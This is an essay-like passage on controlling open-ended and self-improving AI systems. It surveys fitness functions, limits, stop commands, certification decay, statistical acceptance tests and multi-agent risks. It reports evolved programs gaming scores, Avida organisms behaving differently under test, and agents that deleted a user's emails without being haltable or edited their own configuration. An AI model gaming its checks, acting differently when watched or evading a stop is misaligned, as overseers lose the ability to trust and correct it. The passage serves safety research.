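People can control some aspects of a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Nobody knew which programs would evolve in Tierra, but Ray could ensure that each one wrote only to its own memory. But a rule that prevents harm may also prevent discoveries. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this a tension between control and creativity. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including findings that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which probably slows progress a great deal.

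In Avida, a sensible-looking rule that rejected every harmful mutation could have blocked a route to EQU. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU depended on a mutation that had halved the organism's merit one step earlier. The rule would have blocked that step and 17 others on the way to EQU. Other routes might have remained open, since most of the successful populations reached EQU without a harmful mutation immediately beforehand.

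Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how severe the tension is and suggest an experiment to find out. Researchers would give a learning controller an exact description of the outcome they want and let it adjust the incentives in an open-ended system. If the controller still could not produce that outcome, this would show that the system is hard to steer even when the goal is described exactly.

### Does a fitness function give control?

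Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary optimisation, the designer tries to reward the desired result directly. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to that result. For example, a designer might reward survival in the hope that intelligence will evolve. A fitness function therefore gives the designer direct control over how agents are scored, but not over what the agents pursue.

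*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes many cases in which evolved individuals achieved a high score without doing what the researchers intended. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over fast enough to score well. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

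GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced a similar result. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched stored files. One program deleted the files, and it and the other programs then received perfect scores.

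A case from Avida is more worrying for anyone who relies on safety tests. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received them.

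Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the real environment. Some tasks sped up reproduction, and organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

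The organisers selected these stories from 90 submissions about surprising results, so the collection cannot show how often scores fail. The researchers also corrected most of the faults once they saw them. A fitness function has the advantage of giving a designer something to correct, but somebody has to notice that it needs correcting. An empty list is easy to notice, but a subtle fault may not be if the program is too complicated to read.

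Evolved agents that can learn may also pursue something other than the score. Hunger evolved because eating helped people survive, but it now leads many people to overeat. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such divergence can be good, since people value love and justice for more than their effect on reproduction. But people judge this divergence by values that it produced. A designer might have much less reason to welcome agents that diverged from their original incentives.

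### Steering without an objective

The designer of a system without an objective can still limit its resources, its membership and its contact with the world. Researchers have mostly used these limits to encourage variety or study evolution, not to ensure safety, so the guarantees below are based more on how the limits work than on safety trials.

| Method | Where researchers have used it | What it can guarantee if enforced | What it leaves open |
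|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting resources or changing the environment | Tierra, Avida, TerraLingua | A ceiling on the quantity being measured | What individuals do with their share |
| Minimal criterion | Chromaria, POET | Nothing that fails the test is admitted or reproduces | Anything the criterion does not test |
| Restricting what is copied or archived | MAP-Elites, TerraLingua's Inert version | Excluded items have no direct influence on later ones | Harm done before exclusion |
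| Restricting who interacts | Avida's separate memories | No direct effects across the barrier | Indirect effects through anything shared |
| Human or model judgement | Picbreeder, OpenLife | A judge has examined what it selects | The judge's mistakes |
| Stopping | Ouroboros, a self-modifying coding agent | The halted processes take no further action | Effects that have already spread |

A limit is usually more dependable than an incentive. No Tierran organism could write to another's memory, but when Ray gave organisms processor time in proportion to their length, one evolved to claim twice its real length. Even a strict limit applies only to what the system measures. In another GenProg experiment, researchers capped the processor time a program could use, and some of the repaired programs stayed within the cap by sleeping forever, so they never finished.

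Changing the environment is particularly hard to do safely because the effects of a change spread through so many interactions. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and failed to control their target pest, with foxes that breeders made tame in about 30 generations. The breeders could inspect each fox before deciding whether to breed from it, whereas nobody controlled which toads bred. Two examples cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that repeated selection by a judge gives more control than a single change to an ecosystem.

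Human judgement is slow, however. A person who spends ten seconds on each individual would need about 116 days without a break to examine a million. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's preferences and using it to guide selection. This reduces the time people spend judging but creates another score that individuals can satisfy in unintended ways. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them.

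Filtering an archive can also come too late, because a robot that damages itself during a trial is already damaged when the algorithm decides not to keep its controller. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem of finding good solutions without ever trying dangerous ones "selective discovery". They propose a test based on MAP-Elites, in which the algorithm must find excellent solutions for some cells of the grid without ever finding good ones for a list of forbidden cells. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without ever driving a robot into a wall.

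Restrictions can have side effects too. Stopping TerraLingua's agents from reading one another's notes limited what spread, but the agents also stole more energy and helped one another less.

A stop command works only if it does not depend on the system to carry it out. Sheth and colleagues report that a user could not remotely halt the OpenClaw agent when it began deleting the user's emails. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that modifies its own core but has a halt command that ends its processes before the agent can handle the message. Operators can also inspect and reverse changes to its code. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the effects it was built to reverse. For example, restoring earlier code does not recall a payment or message that the agent has already sent.

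### Why approval may not last

Sheth and colleagues argue that approving an open-ended system's current outputs does not certify its later ones. In simplified notation, let *R*(*t*, *s*) be the harm that an observer with the information available at time *t* expects from the output at a later time *s*. If ε is the highest acceptable level of expected harm, certification fails when there are times *t* < *s* < *u* for which

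*R*(*t*, *s*) ≤ ε and *R*(*t*, *u*) > ε

Suppose an agent writes one software tool a week, and its reviewers accept expected damage of up to £100 per tool. They expect £20 of damage from next week's tool but £500 from one written a year from now, which may combine many earlier tools in unexamined ways. The reviewers can reasonably approve next week's tool, but that approval does not justify leaving the agent to run for a year.

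Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time *t*, so it describes a failure that the reviewers could anticipate, for instance by giving their approval an expiry date. It does not cover the more dangerous case in which they wrongly expect little harm from a later output.

Some evidence suggests that agents can become less safe as they change. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent, which learns to use software through the screen, went from completing 39.5 per cent of tasks unsafely to 55.3 per cent on one benchmark. In other work covered by the survey, agents that had gained experience only on harmless tasks became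 easier to attack on high-risk ones. These results show that safety can decline without anyone intending it, but most of them come from text and code, and SEAgent was not very safe to begin with.

Most of the remedies Sheth and colleagues propose replace a single approval with supervision throughout a run. Lightweight monitors would screen every output and refer doubtful ones to people or more capable models with the power to stop an output from influencing later rounds. Evaluators would keep updating their tests and try to provoke failures in the whole process, not just in one version of an agent. The system would also have to obey some fixed rules, and a "complexity budget" would limit how much its outputs could change at once, so that reviewers could keep up. Sheth and colleagues present these as directions for research and do not test them.

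They also suggest keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If that distance is one unit and the set of safe behaviours never grows, the system can never move more than one unit from the set, which may rule out most discoveries. If every newly approved behaviour joins the set, 50 approvals could take the system 50 units from where it started, and the limit's protection would depend on how reliably the approvals identify safe behaviour.

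### Can repeated testing be enough?

One reply to Sheth and colleagues is that approval does not need to last if someone tests every change before adopting it. Many self-improving agents already keep only changes that raise their score on a small set of test questions. But scores can also rise by luck. If a useless change has a 30 per cent chance of appearing to help, an agent that tries 100 useless changes will adopt about 30 of them.

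*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule based on betting. The old and new versions of the agent answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and by 0.5 whenever only the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20.

Eight wins in a row would take the stake past 20, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the new version would need ten wins. If the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many questions the agent answers.

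ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models guided by a prompt. A separate language model suggested one change to the prompt per round. In runs that offered one real improvement among many doubtful changes, 30 to 42 per cent of the changes adopted under the usual rule did not help. With the betting rule, the agents adopted only the real improvement and needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations. This is some evidence against Sheth and colleagues' claim that speed, novelty and safety necessarily trade off against one another. A poorly designed process can be both slow and unreliable, so there may be room to improve speed and reliability together.

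The 5 per cent limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that considers 100 useless changes could still adopt five on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk over the whole run. One of their schedules allows test number *k* an error probability of

δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With δ at 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.83 per cent and the third about 0.42 per cent. These probabilities never add up to more than 5 per cent, even in an endless run. Later changes need stronger evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. With ZayxShawn's bets, the first change would need ten straight wins and the hundredth would need 31.

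In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) allow some errors but limit the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse. In tests on question answering and programming, an average of 2.78 per cent of the changes their method accepted were inferior, compared with 45.59 per cent under the usual rule. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test questions can inflate later scores.

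These methods answer part of the certification argument by testing each new version, but they bring back a fixed objective. Wu and colleagues need a fixed score to guarantee steady improvement, and their agents must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of errors. Repeated testing protects against lucky results, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing. The GenProg program that returned an empty list would have passed such a test, because its score really was higher.

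A rule that accepts only improvements would also have rejected the harmful mutation on which EQU depended in Avida. Gao and colleagues' method can accept small losses, but these can accumulate. If an agent adopts 20 changes that each lower its score by 0.9 points, it ends up 18 points worse. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this problem in medical prediction models, where it is called "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor would help, much as Ofria solved his problem by comparing organisms with their ancestors.

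Tests can also miss rare harms. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. And if a new capability makes a new kind of harm possible, the existing test may not measure it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that ordinary reasoning about validation applies when researchers fix the range of candidates in advance and control their complexity. But an open-ended system is interesting largely because it might go beyond such a range.

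Designers can deliberately limit a system's range of behaviours. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) leaves the underlying language model unchanged and lets the agent modify only a small add-on and the software around the model. Sengupta acknowledges that the tests can then only select among behaviours the model already produces. On two strong models, the full system still solved four or five more of 52 programming tasks than a control version, but the choice of model mattered more.

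The better argument against Sheth and colleagues combines testing with limits on what an agent can affect. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time, and isolating them from other systems. It also recommends that an agent not gain the authority to use a new capability just by creating it. For example, someone who caps an agent's spending at £50 does not need to predict what it will try to buy.

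Such limits work less well when the danger lies in information. In an example from Sheth and colleagues, an isolated system designs a harmful pathogen, and the isolation does not help once a person reads the design and uses it. Repeated testing and strict limits could together be enough for a system whose possible harms are measurable and whose outputs stay contained. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* considers it an open question whether systems that change themselves without any human input can stay safe from one cycle to the next.

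### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that arises only from their interaction. Suppose each agent forwards every message it receives to two colleagues who might find it useful. A test of one agent would find two harmless messages. In a large network, the twentieth round of forwarding would produce about a million messages, which could overwhelm the system even though every agent followed a reasonable rule.

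Agents can also change what a piece of information is used for. One agent might write a guess in a shared file, a second might summarise it as a fact, and a third might treat the summary as an instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that safety checks must follow information as its role changes, because content acceptable in one role may not be in another. Deleting the original guess would not remove the summary or undo what the third agent did. The survey also says researchers still need to test how separate safeguards work together while agents keep updating.

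Studies of agent populations give some support to these concerns. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* finds that coordination can create a bias in a group whose members individually have none. *TerraLingua* reports that its runs developed differently from one another and traces the differences to particular innovations and forms of organisation. A population that behaves well in one run may therefore behave differently in the next, even with the same model and rules.

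Auber concludes from his experiments with shared pictures that designers cannot align a network of agents by working on each agent separately. He proposes making inequalities of influence visible so that participants can challenge them. His conclusion about design does not depend on his weaker claim that hierarchy is inevitable, because the message-forwarding example shows that testing agents individually can be insufficient.

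Some researchers are more hopeful and expect groups of agents to come to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination is not evidence of safety, since agents can coordinate on something harmful. Designers who rely on barriers between agents also need to check that those barriers work in practice.

Evaluators can test whole populations instead of individual agents, but each run then counts as only one observation, however many agents take part. If none of 20 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That estimate applies only while the agents, their tools and their connections stay much the same.
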